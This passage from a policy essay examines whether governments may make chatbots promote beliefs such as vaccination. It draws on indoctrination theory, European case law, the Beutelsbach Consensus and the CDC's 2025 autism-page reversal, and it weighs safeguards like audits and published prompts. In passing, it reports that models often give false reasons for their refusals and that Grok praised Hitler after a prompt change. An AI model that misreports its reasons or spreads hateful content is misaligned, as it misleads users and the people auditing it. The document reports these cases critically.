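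The Philippines also passed an emergency law that March, with penalties of up to two months in prison for spreading false information about the crisis. Within days, the authorities charged two online journalists over reports about COVID-19. The law expired in June 2020, but five years later a new bill on false information in general listed public health among the interests it would protect.

In January 2020, police in Wuhan, China, used existing law to reprimand Li Wenliang, a doctor, for spreading false statements after he warned colleagues about a dangerous new illness. He was right about the danger, and he died of COVID-19 the following month. His case shows the central weakness of rules against false statements. Officials may have to decide what is false before anyone knows, and they may have their own reasons for wanting a warning to be false.

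Figures on jailed journalists give some idea of how governments use laws against false news, although they aren't limited to health. CNTI (2024), a research centre on news and technology, cites the Committee to Protect Journalists' count of 363 journalists in jail worldwide in 2022. Thirty-nine of them were jailed for breaking rules on "fake news" or disinformation.

These cases are good evidence that a government can use a health rule against its critics, but much weaker evidence that one country's health rule caused another's. The 17 laws of 2020 all came during the same emergency, so governments could have adopted similar powers independently. Precedents within each country may matter more. Hungary's government used a health crisis to create an offence that it could apply in other kinds of emergency, and it didn't need to copy another country to do so.

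### Laws that didn't last

Many of the health measures have ended. Abbas and colleagues found 34 measures on online information, on health and other subjects, that governments had repealed, withdrawn or replaced, or that courts had struck down. Sixteen were temporary COVID-19 rules that ended with the emergency. Bolivia repealed its misinformation law. But governments have added rules on other subjects faster than they have removed health measures, and Abbas and colleagues see no general retreat from regulation.

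Malaysia's Anti-Fake News Act shows how much reversing a speech law can depend on politics. Soon after the act took effect in April 2018, a court convicted a man for saying in a YouTube video that police had taken 50 minutes to respond to a shooting. The police said it took them eight. The government that passed the act lost power the next month, and its successor tried to repeal it. The opposition-controlled upper house blocked the first attempt, but the repeal passed in December 2019. In March 2021, another government used emergency powers to issue an ordinance that created a similar offence for false news about COVID-19 or the emergency itself. That ordinance has since lapsed.

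France's Constitutional Council struck down many provisions of the country's law against online hate in June 2020, before they could take effect. It objected that private companies would have to decide what was illegal without a judge, and that the short deadlines and heavy penalties would push them to delete lawful posts. Critics had made the same complaints about NetzDG.

If voters can replace the government or judges can overrule it, a democracy can still get rid of a speech rule it copied from another democracy. A country where neither is possible has fewer ways to get rid of a bad rule, regardless of where the rule originated.

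### What came first in China

China can't have copied its requirements for online values from today's persuasive health chatbots, because the requirements are older. According to Chesterman, China has made internet users register under their real names since at least 2012. Its internet law included core socialist values by 2017, and its 2023 rules for generative AI came before the HPV chatbot trials of 2024 and 2025.

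Many governments learned to think of shaping beliefs as a public service from health campaigns, which are much older than chatbots. But the Chinese Communist Party has been producing propaganda since the 1920s and had little need to learn this from health campaigns.

Russia's 2026 law came after the first trials of persuasive vaccine chatbots, so the trials could have influenced it, but the timing alone doesn't suggest that they did. The decree that lists Russia's traditional values dates from November 2022, and Putin's stated worry was about foreign values in AI models. A Russian or Chinese official could still cite a vaccine chatbot to defend an existing mandate, as Kremlin representatives cited European laws to defend Russia's 2019 penalties for false news.

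The Chinese dates provide very little evidence about precedent inside democracies, where voters and judges could block a mandate. Testing whether health targets make voters and judges more likely to accept one would require comparing, over time, democracies that adopted such targets with democracies that didn't. The chatbots are only a few years old, so the lack of a clear case so far is weak evidence that none will come.

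Germany's NetzDG offers the best available hint of how a democracy's speech rules might spread. Germany passed the law in 2017, France's lower house approved a similar bill in 2019, and Austria proposed its own in 2020. If a democracy required every chatbot to encourage vaccination, other democracies might well be the first to copy the rule.

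## Telling health information from indoctrination

The argument from precedent assumes that no stable line separates a health message from official ideology. Schools needed such a line long before chatbots existed, because the state often writes the syllabus and the pupils can't leave. Philosophers of education have argued for decades about when teaching becomes indoctrination. In 1976 a European court and a group of German educators each gave a practical answer.

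### Four accounts of indoctrination

"To indoctrinate" once meant little more than to teach. It became an accusation with the rise of John Dewey's progressive education movement in the United States. By the 1960s philosophers were trying to define it, and Ivan Snook collected many of their attempts in *Concepts of indoctrination* (1972). The philosophers disagreed about whether to define it by what a teacher teaches, the method used, the teacher's aim, or the result.

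Antony Flew, and later I. M. M. Gregory and R. G. Woods, defined indoctrination by its content. On their view, people can only be indoctrinated with doctrines, such as religious or political creeds, which nobody can show to be true in the ordinary way. J. P. White replied with an essay called "Indoctrination Without Doctrines?" One example of this would be a teacher who drills a class to repeat that the Earth goes round the Sun and punishes anyone who asks how astronomers know. The pupils would hold this true belief as if it were a creed, although it isn't one.

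Willis Moore's essay in the same collection is about method. The Blog of the APA's *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (2026) describes a test based on method, which asks whether someone instils beliefs "with no regard for argument or evidence". But parents teach a two-year-old not to run into the road without offering any evidence, and few people would call that indoctrination. *Indoctrination* (Ranalli, 2022) raises the possibility that some indoctrination is unavoidable or even good, in which case the toddler's lesson could count as acceptable indoctrination. The test also misses propagandists who argue well. When researchers told GPT-4o to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate statements, it offered plenty of carefully selected arguments and evidence.

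White and Snook thought that intention mattered most. For Snook, a person indoctrinates by teaching with the intent that pupils believe something whatever the evidence. White, quoted in Lang (2009), held that a child should believe a claim only after seeing good grounds for it. This emphasis on intention makes it hard to classify a sincere teacher who grew up under a dictatorship, believes its version of history, and wants her pupils to think for themselves, but has only the official textbooks to teach from. Her pupils may end up unable to imagine any other version, though she didn't intend this.

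The last account defines indoctrination by its outcome, usually a closed mind. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena have defended a version of it, as has Rebecca Taylor. On this account, a sincere teacher can indoctrinate pupils, but a propagandist who fails to close their minds does not. East German schools gave compulsory lessons in Marxism-Leninism for decades, and many pupils never believed what they were taught. The account wrongly implies that those pupils' lessons weren't indoctrination.

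The most useful definition for chatbots draws on the last two accounts. Indoctrination is teaching meant to make learners hold a belief so firmly that they stop weighing evidence against it. Under this definition, teaching can be indoctrination even if it fails or the belief is true. In the case of the sincere teacher, we can ask what the ministry that wrote her textbooks intended. Similarly, we don't need to know whether a language model has intentions, because we can ask what the people who wrote its system prompt and chose its training intended.

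By this definition, a chatbot can have a belief target without indoctrinating anyone. The prompt in the HPV trial with GPT-4o was advocacy, because it told the chatbot to persuade parents but did not tell it to make them ignore later evidence. Outsiders can rarely prove what a chatbot's makers intended, so a usable test has to rely on what people can observe.

### Sex education in Denmark

In 1970 Denmark made sex education compulsory in its state schools. Unwanted pregnancies and abortions had been rising, according to *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark*, a case summary by the children's rights organisation CRIN. Parents had been able to keep their children out of sex education lessons, but the new law spread the material across other subjects, so there was no longer a separate lesson to miss. Three couples objected as Christians that parents should give this kind of teaching,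 and took their case to Strasbourg.

The parents relied mainly on a clause in the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights. The clause obliges states to respect parents' right to have their children taught in line with their own religious and philosophical convictions. In the *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen Case* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the parents on this clause by six votes to one.

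The judges began by noting that almost every school subject touches on somebody's convictions. If parents could veto anything that did, schools could hardly teach. The state may therefore decide what goes into the curriculum, including material that some parents dislike, but it must convey that material in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner". Law and Pluralism's *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark* puts that phrase at the centre of its account of the ruling. The state may not pursue an aim of indoctrination that fails to respect parents' convictions, which the Court called the limit that states must not exceed.

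The court then considered whether Denmark had crossed the limit. Danish officials plainly hoped to change behaviour, since they wanted fewer unwanted pregnancies, abortions and cases of venereal disease. The judges accepted that this was a moral aim, but a very general one that a democracy may pursue. The content of the lessons counted in Denmark's favour, because they gave pupils knowledge to protect themselves and did not advocate a particular kind of sexual behaviour.

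Parents who objected could also go on advising their children at home or send them to a private school. The state subsidised private schools heavily and let them decide how much sex education to offer beyond the biology of reproduction.

The parents also argued that since Danish schools excused children from religious lessons, they should excuse them from these lessons too. The Court answered that the two differ in kind, because religious instruction spreads tenets and not mere knowledge.

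One judge, Alfred Verdross, thought the majority had drawn this distinction in the wrong place. He accepted that the biology of reproduction was neutral, but argued that teaching children about contraception affects their consciences however objectively a teacher does it. He had a point, since a lesson can be accurate in every sentence and still suggest what is normal by what it covers. The majority in effect replied that a state that had to avoid all such suggestions couldn't teach anything. The Court was also mainly judging the Danish law rather than any actual lesson, and it warned that a careless or crusading teacher could still end up indoctrinating pupils.

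Under the ruling, wanting healthier citizens didn't make Denmark's lessons indoctrination, so it wouldn't make a vaccine chatbot indoctrination either. But a chatbot told to get parents to vaccinate advocates a particular behaviour, which Denmark's lessons didn't. The library-based chatbot in Shanghai and Anhui mostly answered questions, so it is closer to what the Court approved.

The Court was protecting children in compulsory lessons, though. Adults who can close a chat window need less protection, but pupils whose school may use only officially approved models need at least as much as the Danish pupils did. The ruling does not legally bind China or Russia, the two governments with the strictest values rules for chatbots, because China was never a party to the Convention and Russia ceased to be one in 2022.

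### The Beutelsbach Consensus

German educators reached their answer without a court. In the 1970s conservatives and the left were fighting bitterly over how schools should teach politics, and in 1976 a conference in the small town of Beutelsbach looked for a minimum that both could accept. Hans-Georg Wehling, who took the minutes, published the result in 1977 under a title that ended in a question mark, because it was only a proposal. It stuck anyway. The Federal Agency for Civic Education, or bpb (2016), was still reprinting Wehling's text almost forty years later. It has three principles:

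1. Teachers must not overwhelm pupils, by whatever means, to get them to adopt desirable opinions instead of forming their own judgment.
2. Whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics must appear as controversial in the classroom.
3. Pupils must learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests in it, and to look for ways of influencing it in line with those interests.

The third principle, which Berufsbildung NRW's *Beutelsbacher Konsens* reproduces in German, goes further than anything the Strasbourg judges asked for. Under it, state teachers should equip pupils to challenge the state. A chatbot built on that principle would help a user who disliked a policy work out what to do about it.

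The second principle has a gap when scholars agree on a question but politicians don't. Some politicians deny that humans are warming the climate, for example, though climate scientists do not seriously dispute it. Bildung Hessen, the school portal of the state of Hesse, gives teachers guidance on applying the Beutelsbach Consensus to climate denial and pseudoscientific claims. The sensible reading is that a teacher presents a factual question as open only if researchers are divided over it, and a question about what to do as open if citizens are. A teacher would then present it as settled that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but treat whether to tax it as open to debate.

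### Six criteria

The court ruling, the German principles and the philosophers' counterexamples suggest six questions about a message that a government or health agency wants chatbots to spread.

1. Can people check the claim? This is what "objective" has to mean if it is to restrain anyone.
2. Does the evidence hold up without the government? Ideally, researchers whom it doesn't pay, in countries it doesn't run, have found the same thing.
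3. Does the belief help whoever is in power to stay there? If so, officials have a motive to promote it whether or not it is true.
4. Does the chatbot answer objections, including the good ones?
5. Can people leave, by closing the chat, using another product or ignoring the advice?
6. Would the message survive a change of government?

The questions about objections and leaving come directly from Kjeldsen and Beutelsbach. Neither resolved who decides what is objective when the state writes the syllabus. The questions about independent evidence and a change of government address that issue.

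A bad answer to one of these questions is a reason to look harder at the others, but the answers aren't points to add up. For example, "Be kind to your neighbours" is impossible to verify but harmless to spread, and "Inflation has fallen" helps the party in power but may well be true.

The answers about objections and leaving depend on how a chatbot delivers a message. The other four depend mostly on the message itself, and five examples show how they vary:

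| Message | Can people check it? | Does the evidence hold up without the government? | Does it help rulers keep power? | Would it survive a change of government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This vaccine prevents cervical cancer" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Vaccinate your daughter" | Partly | Mostly | No | Usually |
| "Good citizens vaccinate" | No | There is none to test | Slightly | Perhaps |
| "Have more children" | Partly | Partly | Sometimes | Often not |
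| "Taiwan is part of China" | Partly | No | Yes | Uncertain |

The claim that the HPV vaccine prevents cervical cancer does well on all four. Researchers in Sweden, England and Scotland have compared vaccinated and unvaccinated women using separate national records, and found far less cervical cancer among those vaccinated young. An honest chatbot would add that the vaccine doesn't stop every case, so women still need screening.

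"Vaccinate your daughter" is advice, and it depends on some judgments that can't be settled by trials alone. Someone has to decide whether the protection is worth the price and the small risk of side effects, and whether to include boys, as many countries do. Before November 2025, when China began offering the HPV vaccine free to girls from the age of 13, a parent there could accept every medical fact and still reasonably wait for a cheaper option. Health agencies can give this advice without indoctrinating anyone if they explain their reasons and present it as advice.

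The slogan "good citizens vaccinate" is about loyalty rather than disease. An agency could instead make the checkable claim that a vaccinated person is less likely to pass the virus on. The slogan implies that a parent who has doubts is a bad citizen for having them. A government could use the same wording to promote any behaviour it wants, as in "good citizens report their neighbours" or "good citizens vote for the ruling party". Of the health messages here, this one could most easily prepare people for an ideological mandate.

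Encouragement to have more children can range from health information to indoctrination. A health service that explains how fertility declines with age is giving people facts they can check, while a government that tells couples to have a third child for the nation is taking a side on a very personal decision. China's government restricted many families to one child from around 1980 until the end of 2015 and now urges people to have more, a reversal that happened without a change of government. In Russia, a law of November 2024 banned "propaganda" for not having children. Once people can't lawfully argue the other side, a chatbot can't answer objections fairly, and even a mild official slogan becomes hard to distinguish from doctrine.

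Taiwan's status involves both facts and a dispute. Anyone can check that the People's Republic of China has never governed the island and that people there elect their own president. Whether Taiwan ought to be part of China is a political question, and governments and lawyers also disagree about its legal status. Chinese rules treat one answer as separatism, so a Chinese chatbot can't present the question as controversial. A chatbot elsewhere that stated "Taiwan is a country" as plain fact would also be leaving out the dispute. The table lists the claim that Taiwan is part of China as "uncertain" because a democratic Chinese government might well keep it. Even if it did, no chatbot should present the claim as settled.

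A chatbot can indoctrinate people even when what it tells them is true. It could tell schoolchildren that the vaccine prevents cancer, refuse to discuss side effects and report any pupil who logged off. It would then be teaching a true belief in a way that closes pupils' minds, much like the teacher with the Sun.

### What the CDC changed

The examples so far rest on the assumption that a health agency is at least trying to report the evidence. In November 2025 the CDC, the American health agency, made that hard to assume.

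Until then, the CDC told parents on its *Autism and Vaccines* page that studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". It also said that researchers had found no link with any vaccine ingredient. The section headed "Vaccines do not cause autism" summarized a review by the National Academy of Medicine, a 2013 CDC study and nine studies that the CDC had run or paid for since 2003. The source list also included two large Danish studies.

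On 19 November 2025 the CDC reversed the message. It now wrote that "vaccines do not cause autism" was "not an evidence-based claim", because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause it. It also wrote that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. The old heading stayed, with an asterisk. According to a footnote, it remained only because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, a Republican and a doctor, had backed Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary after Kennedy promised to leave such statements up.

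In its new argument, the CDC treats two groups of vaccines differently. For the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, it concedes that official reviews found strong evidence of no association, but objects that the evidence is only observational. For vaccines given in the first year of life, such as the one against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, it cites reviews that found the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a causal link. The CDC concludes from this that the old statement broke the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to publish objective information.

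The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, quoted Jay Richards of the Heritage Foundation defending the change. Richards said that public health agencies had generally avoided the studies that could settle the question. The defenders are at least right that researchers have studied some vaccines much more than others, and an unqualified heading hides this.

But reviewers often use "inadequate to accept or reject" when a condition is too rare or the cases are too few to study, according to the advocacy group Voices for Vaccines, and the phrase doesn't mean that they suspected a link. More than 25 large studies have found no link. David Mandell, an autism researcher in Philadelphia, told KFF Health News that science can't prove a negative. An agency that had to rule out every possible harm before calling a safety claim evidence-based couldn't say that bread is safe.

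Some of the page's other evidence misleads people with true statements. The CDC mentions a large Danish study that found no increased risk from aluminium in vaccines, then picks out one result from its supplementary tables, a higher rate of Asperger's syndrome among children born between 2007 and 2018. With enough subgroups, a few will look alarming by chance. The CDC also points out that autism diagnoses have risen along with the number of childhood vaccines. Voices for Vaccines replies that diagnoses kept rising between 2000 and 2020, although most major childhood vaccines were already in use.

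Many parents sincerely suspect a link between vaccines and autism. According to CDC figures, about half of parents with autistic children think vaccines played some part. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) attributes this suspicion to timing, because doctors often first identify autism between 12 and 24 months of age, when children also get several of their vaccines.

The scientific response was close to unanimous. AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025) called the new claim false and cited nearly three decades of research on millions of people. Paul Offit, who helped invent a rotavirus vaccine, told CIDRAP News that the CDC had become "a propaganda machine" for Kennedy's theories. The head of a coalition of current and former staff told KFF Health News that the agency had not consulted its own group on developmental disabilities.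 The World Health Organization reviewed research published through 2025 and again found that the most rigorous studies don't support a causal link.

In July 2026 the CDC edited the page again, changing only the footnote. Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports that the agency removed the reference to Cassidy, added a note that "Scientists have not identified the root causes of autism," and promised updates. Cassidy accepted the edit as a sign of good faith and agreed to support the president's nominee to run the agency, but he still called the page wrong and likely to frighten parents.

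The edit also left in a 2010 study of hepatitis B vaccine and autism in boys, according to NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*. Its publisher had retracted it in May, after a statistical reviewer found "fundamental methodological flaws". Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*, found that the research that was supposed to fill the gap had produced no evidence by August that vaccines cause autism. By then, President Trump, who publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism, had ordered changes to childhood vaccination anyway.

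### Why "follow the health authority" fails

A rule that a chatbot may encourage any belief the national health agency endorses would be convenient, because developers would know what to do and nobody would have to judge the science. The chatbot in Shanghai and Anhui worked roughly like this, with a library drawn only from health authorities.

If an American company had built the same chatbot from CDC pages, the chatbot would have told a parent on 18 November 2025 that vaccines don't cause autism, and told another parent two days later that nobody knows. No study published in between had changed the evidence. The chatbot might even have given both answers on the same day, because another CDC page still said that studies "continue to show no relationship between vaccines and autism" (The Washington Times, 2025).

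So the rule lets whoever runs the agency decide what chatbots should lead people to believe. A duty on chatbots to repeat official health advice would have looked harmless under one health secretary but would have required every company to spread doubt about vaccines under the next. This is the strongest evidence so far that a belief target set in the public interest can change without anyone rewriting the rule. It also shows that the danger extends beyond subjects like patriotism.

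The CDC page also shows a risk in building persuasive health chatbots. In explaining the change, the agency wrote that it and other federal bodies had made the old statement "to prevent vaccine hesitancy". It was accusing its own earlier staff of choosing a message for its effect on the public. The accusation is weak, because the evidence supported the old statement whatever the motive for publishing it. But it would be much easier to believe about a chatbot that had actually been instructed to persuade parents.

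The six criteria handle the case better if one is corrected. Neither version of the page passes a simple test of surviving a change of government, because the new administration threw out the old wording. If a claim had to stay on one agency's website to pass, any government could make a true claim fail by deleting it. The test has to be whether governments that have different politics and don't answer to each other reach the same conclusion from the evidence. The old claim easily passes that test.

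The CDC's old claim that vaccines don't cause autism passes the other tests too. People can check it, and although the CDC paid for much of the research it listed, the Danish studies didn't depend on American officials. People can also check the new claim, that the old one has no basis in evidence, and it is wrong. It is less clear whether the new claim helps anyone keep power. It suits a health secretary who has long argued for a link, but a dislike of vaccines is not the same as a doctrine that keeps a government in office.

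### Whether "follow the scientific consensus" does better

A chatbot that followed the scientific consensus would have given the same answer before and after 19 November. Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) recounts that Kennedy had already dismissed every member of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines and chosen their replacements. He had no such power over the researchers in Copenhagen, and a consensus spread over many countries, universities and medical societies is much harder for one government to capture than an agency whose head it appoints.

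Expert consensus still isn't a complete rule, because it can be wrong, especially early on. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public flatly that COVID-19 was not airborne, and it took many months to change its position. A chatbot that refused to discuss the evidence for airborne spread would have been defending a mistake. This is a reason to ask whether a chatbot will discuss objections, even to claims that nearly all experts accept.

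Experts can also agree about the facts and still disagree about what to do. American doctors have routinely vaccinated children against chickenpox since the 1990s, while Britain added the vaccine to its routine programme only in 2026. Experts in both countries could read the same trials and agreed that the vaccine prevents chickenpox, but they differed over costs and the possible effects on shingles in adults, so there was no consensus that every child should have it.

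The most serious weakness is that a government can manufacture agreement among its own experts. Their agreement is evidence only if they could have disagreed without losing their jobs. In 1948 the Soviet agricultural academy, with Stalin's backing, endorsed Trofim Lysenko's theories of heredity and condemned genetics, and Soviet biologists who disagreed lost their posts. A Soviet chatbot following the national scientific consensus would have taught false claims about wheat. The "mainstream perception" standard in China's testing documents has the same weakness.

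A chatbot should follow the evidence and tell users when an official body departs from it. The best guide to the evidence is agreement among scientists who are free to disagree. If an American parent asked whether vaccines cause autism, the chatbot would say that large studies in several countries have found no link, and that researchers have studied some vaccines more closely than others. It would add that the CDC has taken a different position since November 2025, and explain why most scientists reject that position. The parent could check all of these claims.

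## Safeguards, and how they hold under a hostile government

A health agency can promise that its chatbot will follow the evidence, but the next government can replace the people who made the promise. The CDC's reversal on vaccines and autism happened that way. Laws, expert panels and public records can make such a reversal illegal, slow it down or at least let people see it happening. Most of these safeguards already exist somewhere, and many have failed at least once.

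### A legal bar on compulsion

The most direct safeguard is a law, preferably a constitutional one, that bars the government from making private chatbots adopt official views. In the United States, the First Amendment already provides much of this protection. A White House policy framework for AI, published in March 2026, would also let Americans seek redress when federal agencies try to censor AI platforms or dictate the information they provide, according to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. But the framework isn't law, and in July 2026 the FTC proposed its policy on accuracy, which the groups regard as an attempt to control what chatbots tell people.

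Russia's 1993 constitution contains a stronger safeguard on paper. Article 13 forbids any state or compulsory ideology, and Article 29 bans censorship. Parliament nevertheless tied official status for AI models to traditional values. The government could argue that developers don't have to seek the status. A developer who disagreed would have to persuade the Constitutional Court, and since 2020 the president has been able to ask the upper house to remove the court's judges.

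Even where judges are independent, officials can make requests instead of issuing orders. In the early 1960s, a Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books sent distributors lists of titles it objected to. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court treated this as censorship. Private pressure is harder to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts, including posts about COVID-19 vaccines. The Court did not decide whether the pressure was lawful, largely because the users couldn't show that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had led to the removals. Chatbot users would have the same difficulty proving that a ministry's phone call had led a company to retrain its model.

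A ban on compulsion would stop health agencies from forcing every chatbot to promote vaccination. Judging by the trials, they wouldn't lose much, since they could still publish leaflets and run their own chatbots.

### Experts whom ministers can't easily replace

A health chatbot could take its content from an expert panel instead of a minister. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the CDC on vaccines since 1964, and its recommendations help determine which vaccines insurers and government programmes pay for. But the health secretary appoints its members. On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 of them and began naming replacements two days later.

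According to a federal judge (Murphy, 2026, in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*), Kennedy then skipped the screening that the health department had used for decades. He also removed members of medical organisations from the working groups that review evidence, calling the organisations special interest groups. The new committee voted to change the advice on a preservative in flu vaccines, on COVID-19 vaccines and on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns, and the CDC put each change into its schedules.

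In January 2026 the administration bypassed even the committee Kennedy had chosen. President Trump had ordered a fast comparison with other countries' vaccine schedules. The CDC's director then cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11, on the recommendation of three officials from outside the CDC. A law that governs who sits on a panel therefore also has to stop ministers from acting without it.

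In a preliminary ruling on 16 March 2026, Murphy blocked the January schedule, the three votes and 13 of the appointments, finding that the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) and the other medical groups suing would probably win. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026) explains that federal law requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced", and that the new one probably wasn't. The medical groups could bring this part of the case because Kennedy had excluded them from the working groups, which counted as an injury. Giving outside organisations formal seats on a panel can therefore also give them the right to sue if they are excluded.

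The ruling came nine months after the dismissals and ten weeks after the new schedule, and by then the committee's votes had changed official advice. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the government appealed only against the block on the 13 members. At a hearing in October, some appeal judges doubted that Murphy had properly justified that part of the order. By early December there was no sign of a decision.

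The court's protection also had a drawback. BioWorld's *Judge pauses Kennedy’s changes to ACIP vaccine schedules* quotes Murphy asking "how can a committee meet without nearly the entirety of its membership?" By the October hearing, the committee had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings. The government's lawyers complained that it couldn't issue recommendations on flu shots and other vaccines. Their complaint was fair, even though the government had caused the problem, because the committee can't respond to new evidence without meeting.

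In August 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for changes similar to the ones Murphy had blocked. In *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026), Dorit Reiss, a vaccine law expert, said that such an order can't change the schedule by itself. The official schedule remained as it was in July 2025, but the president had announced a different one as the country's "gold-standard" advice, and Paul Offit expected "confusion and chaos". A chatbot that followed the official schedule would have had to explain to parents why the president disagreed with it.

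Giving the panel more power might not help, at least under American law. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the health secretary can dismiss members of a similar body, the Preventive Services Task Force, at will and review its recommendations, which bind insurers. The Court also noted that the task force stopped being an advisory committee when Congress gave it binding powers. Murphy (2026) pointed this out in *Scheduling Order* and asked whether the same applied to ACIP. According to the government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), the medical groups answered that it didn't, because ACIP's recommendations affect insurance only after the CDC's director adopts them. An American panel that can bind ministers may therefore lose the balance rule that protected ACIP, while one that only advises them can be easier to ignore.

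England arranges this differently. Regulations from 2009 require the health secretary to carry out certain recommendations of the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation if they are cost-effective. Capture, in which a government takes control of a body meant to judge independently, would also be harder if different institutions each chose some of the panel's members, the members' terms ended in different years, and ministers could dismiss them only for misconduct. The panel also needs secure funding. Meta pays for the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust with separate trustees, so the company can't take back money it has already contributed.

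A panel wholly outside government is even harder to dismiss, but it can still be threatened. When the AAP released its own vaccine schedule in August 2025, Kennedy warned the same day that a law shielding doctors and hospitals from liability doesn't cover recommendations that differ from the CDC's list.

### Bans on covert government publicity

Since 1951 Congress has regularly forbidden agencies to spend money on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, interprets this as banning, among other things, messages that hide the government's role. In 2004 it ruled that the agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, had broken this ban by sending television stations ready-made reports on a new drug benefit. A woman in the reports signed off as if she were a journalist, and viewers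 had no way to know that the government had produced them.

The GAO has also applied the rule to social media. In 2015 it ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency, which had written a message supporting its own clean water policy and arranged for supporters to post it from their accounts at the same moment. The message reached about 1.8 million people and didn't identify the agency as its author.

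The same reasoning would apply to an agency that paid a popular parenting app to have its chatbot encourage vaccination without telling parents. It wouldn't apply to America.gov, because everyone can see that the White House runs it.

Enforcement is weak. The GAO rules after the agency has spent the money, and in 2005 the Justice Department told agencies that the GAO's interpretation didn't bind them. It also argued that purely informational material wasn't covert propaganda, even if the agency concealed that it was the source. On that view, an agency could secretly supply a private chatbot with accurate vaccine facts, as long as the material contained no advocacy.

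Openness makes health messaging less effective, since the parents who most distrust the government are the most likely to stop reading when they see its name. An agency can ask a doctors' organisation to speak to them instead, but it has to disclose any payment.

### Published instructions and outside audits

A chatbot's stated purpose is easier to check if its makers publish its belief target and system prompt. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since 2024. Elon Musk's xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after the chatbot started bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. When Grok praised Hitler that July, readers could find a new instruction in the published prompt telling it to be "politically incorrect", which xAI soon removed. Publishing the prompt helped people find a likely cause, but it hadn't stopped xAI from adding the instruction.

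A published prompt also reveals nothing about post-training, and even the prompt's own effects can be hard to predict. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation cite a review by Anna Neumann and colleagues, who found that researchers make contradictory claims about what such instructions can achieve. Readers of a vaccine chatbot's prompt would learn what the health agency wanted, but not whether the chatbot did it. Some parents would also close the chat if they learned that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them. The agency would lose its chance to persuade those parents, but it is hard to see why they shouldn't have that choice.

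Outside auditors can test a chatbot's answers. They could ask a vaccine chatbot the same questions every month, check its facts, and look for side effects or good objections that it had stopped mentioning. They may not need the maker's permission. The Oversight Board tested ten models from six companies through ordinary commercial access, and Meta had no role in the work, although one of the models was its own. But auditors who see only answers can rarely tell what caused them.

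Audits can also measure the wrong thing. The study of Qwen's models found that a program that looked only for refusals missed nearly all the answers that repeated the official account. The digital-rights groups cite a review of tests for language models that found weaknesses in nearly every paper, and they think it is too early for the law to require companies to publish scores on standard tests.

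Requiring audits by law doesn't guarantee that anyone sees them. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year and post the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found audits from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether their tools fall under it, so outsiders couldn't tell who was breaking it. An audit law for chatbots should name the products it covers and let someone other than the maker or the ministry choose the auditor. Russia's plan fails the second condition because the government has assigned all the testing to one state institute.

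Audits take money that an agency could spend on clinics or reminders. They also delay changes, which matters if a vaccine turns out to have a new side effect and the chatbot has to mention it that day. Auditors could check urgent corrections after they go live.

### Publishing what governments ask for

Published prompts and audits may not show that a government was behind a change. The Oversight Board therefore recommends that AI companies disclose government requests about any stage of a model's life, from training to changes after release, and explain how they responded. The companies should also publish a policy on demands that conflict with international human rights law. When a law, a company policy, a formal request or informal pressure affects an answer, they should give users a notice that identifies the restriction and the country.

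Social media companies already do some of this. Google, Meta and X publish figures on government requests to remove content. The Board also pressed Meta to tell people when it deleted their posts at a government's request, and Meta began doing so in 2024.

Notifying users of government interference will be harder with chatbots. When a platform deletes a post, it makes one decision, usually after one request. If a ministry persuades a company to change its chatbot's post-training, the change may slightly affect millions of answers, and the company may not know which. The company can't rely on the chatbot to write the notices either, since models often give false reasons for their refusals. A realistic system would be a public register of requests, with notices only where the company knows that a particular rule blocked an answer.

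Voluntary disclosure can also stop when a company changes hands. In April 2023, about six months after Musk bought Twitter, the company stopped sending copies of takedown demands to Lumen, a public database at Harvard. Laws could require disclosure, but they can also forbid it, as secrecy orders in national security cases already do.

The register would also include requests from health agencies. If the CDC asked a company to correct a vaccine dose its chatbot was getting wrong, vaccine opponents might cite the entry as proof of a conspiracy. But in the *Murthy* case, officials' private messages to platforms about vaccine posts became public anyway, and they looked worse because they had been private.

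### Ways out for users

A parent who can close a chatbot, or ignore it without losing anything, has some protection even if every official safeguard fails. Denmark's subsidised private schools gave objecting parents the same kind of protection. This protection is weakest where someone else, such as a school, chooses the product.

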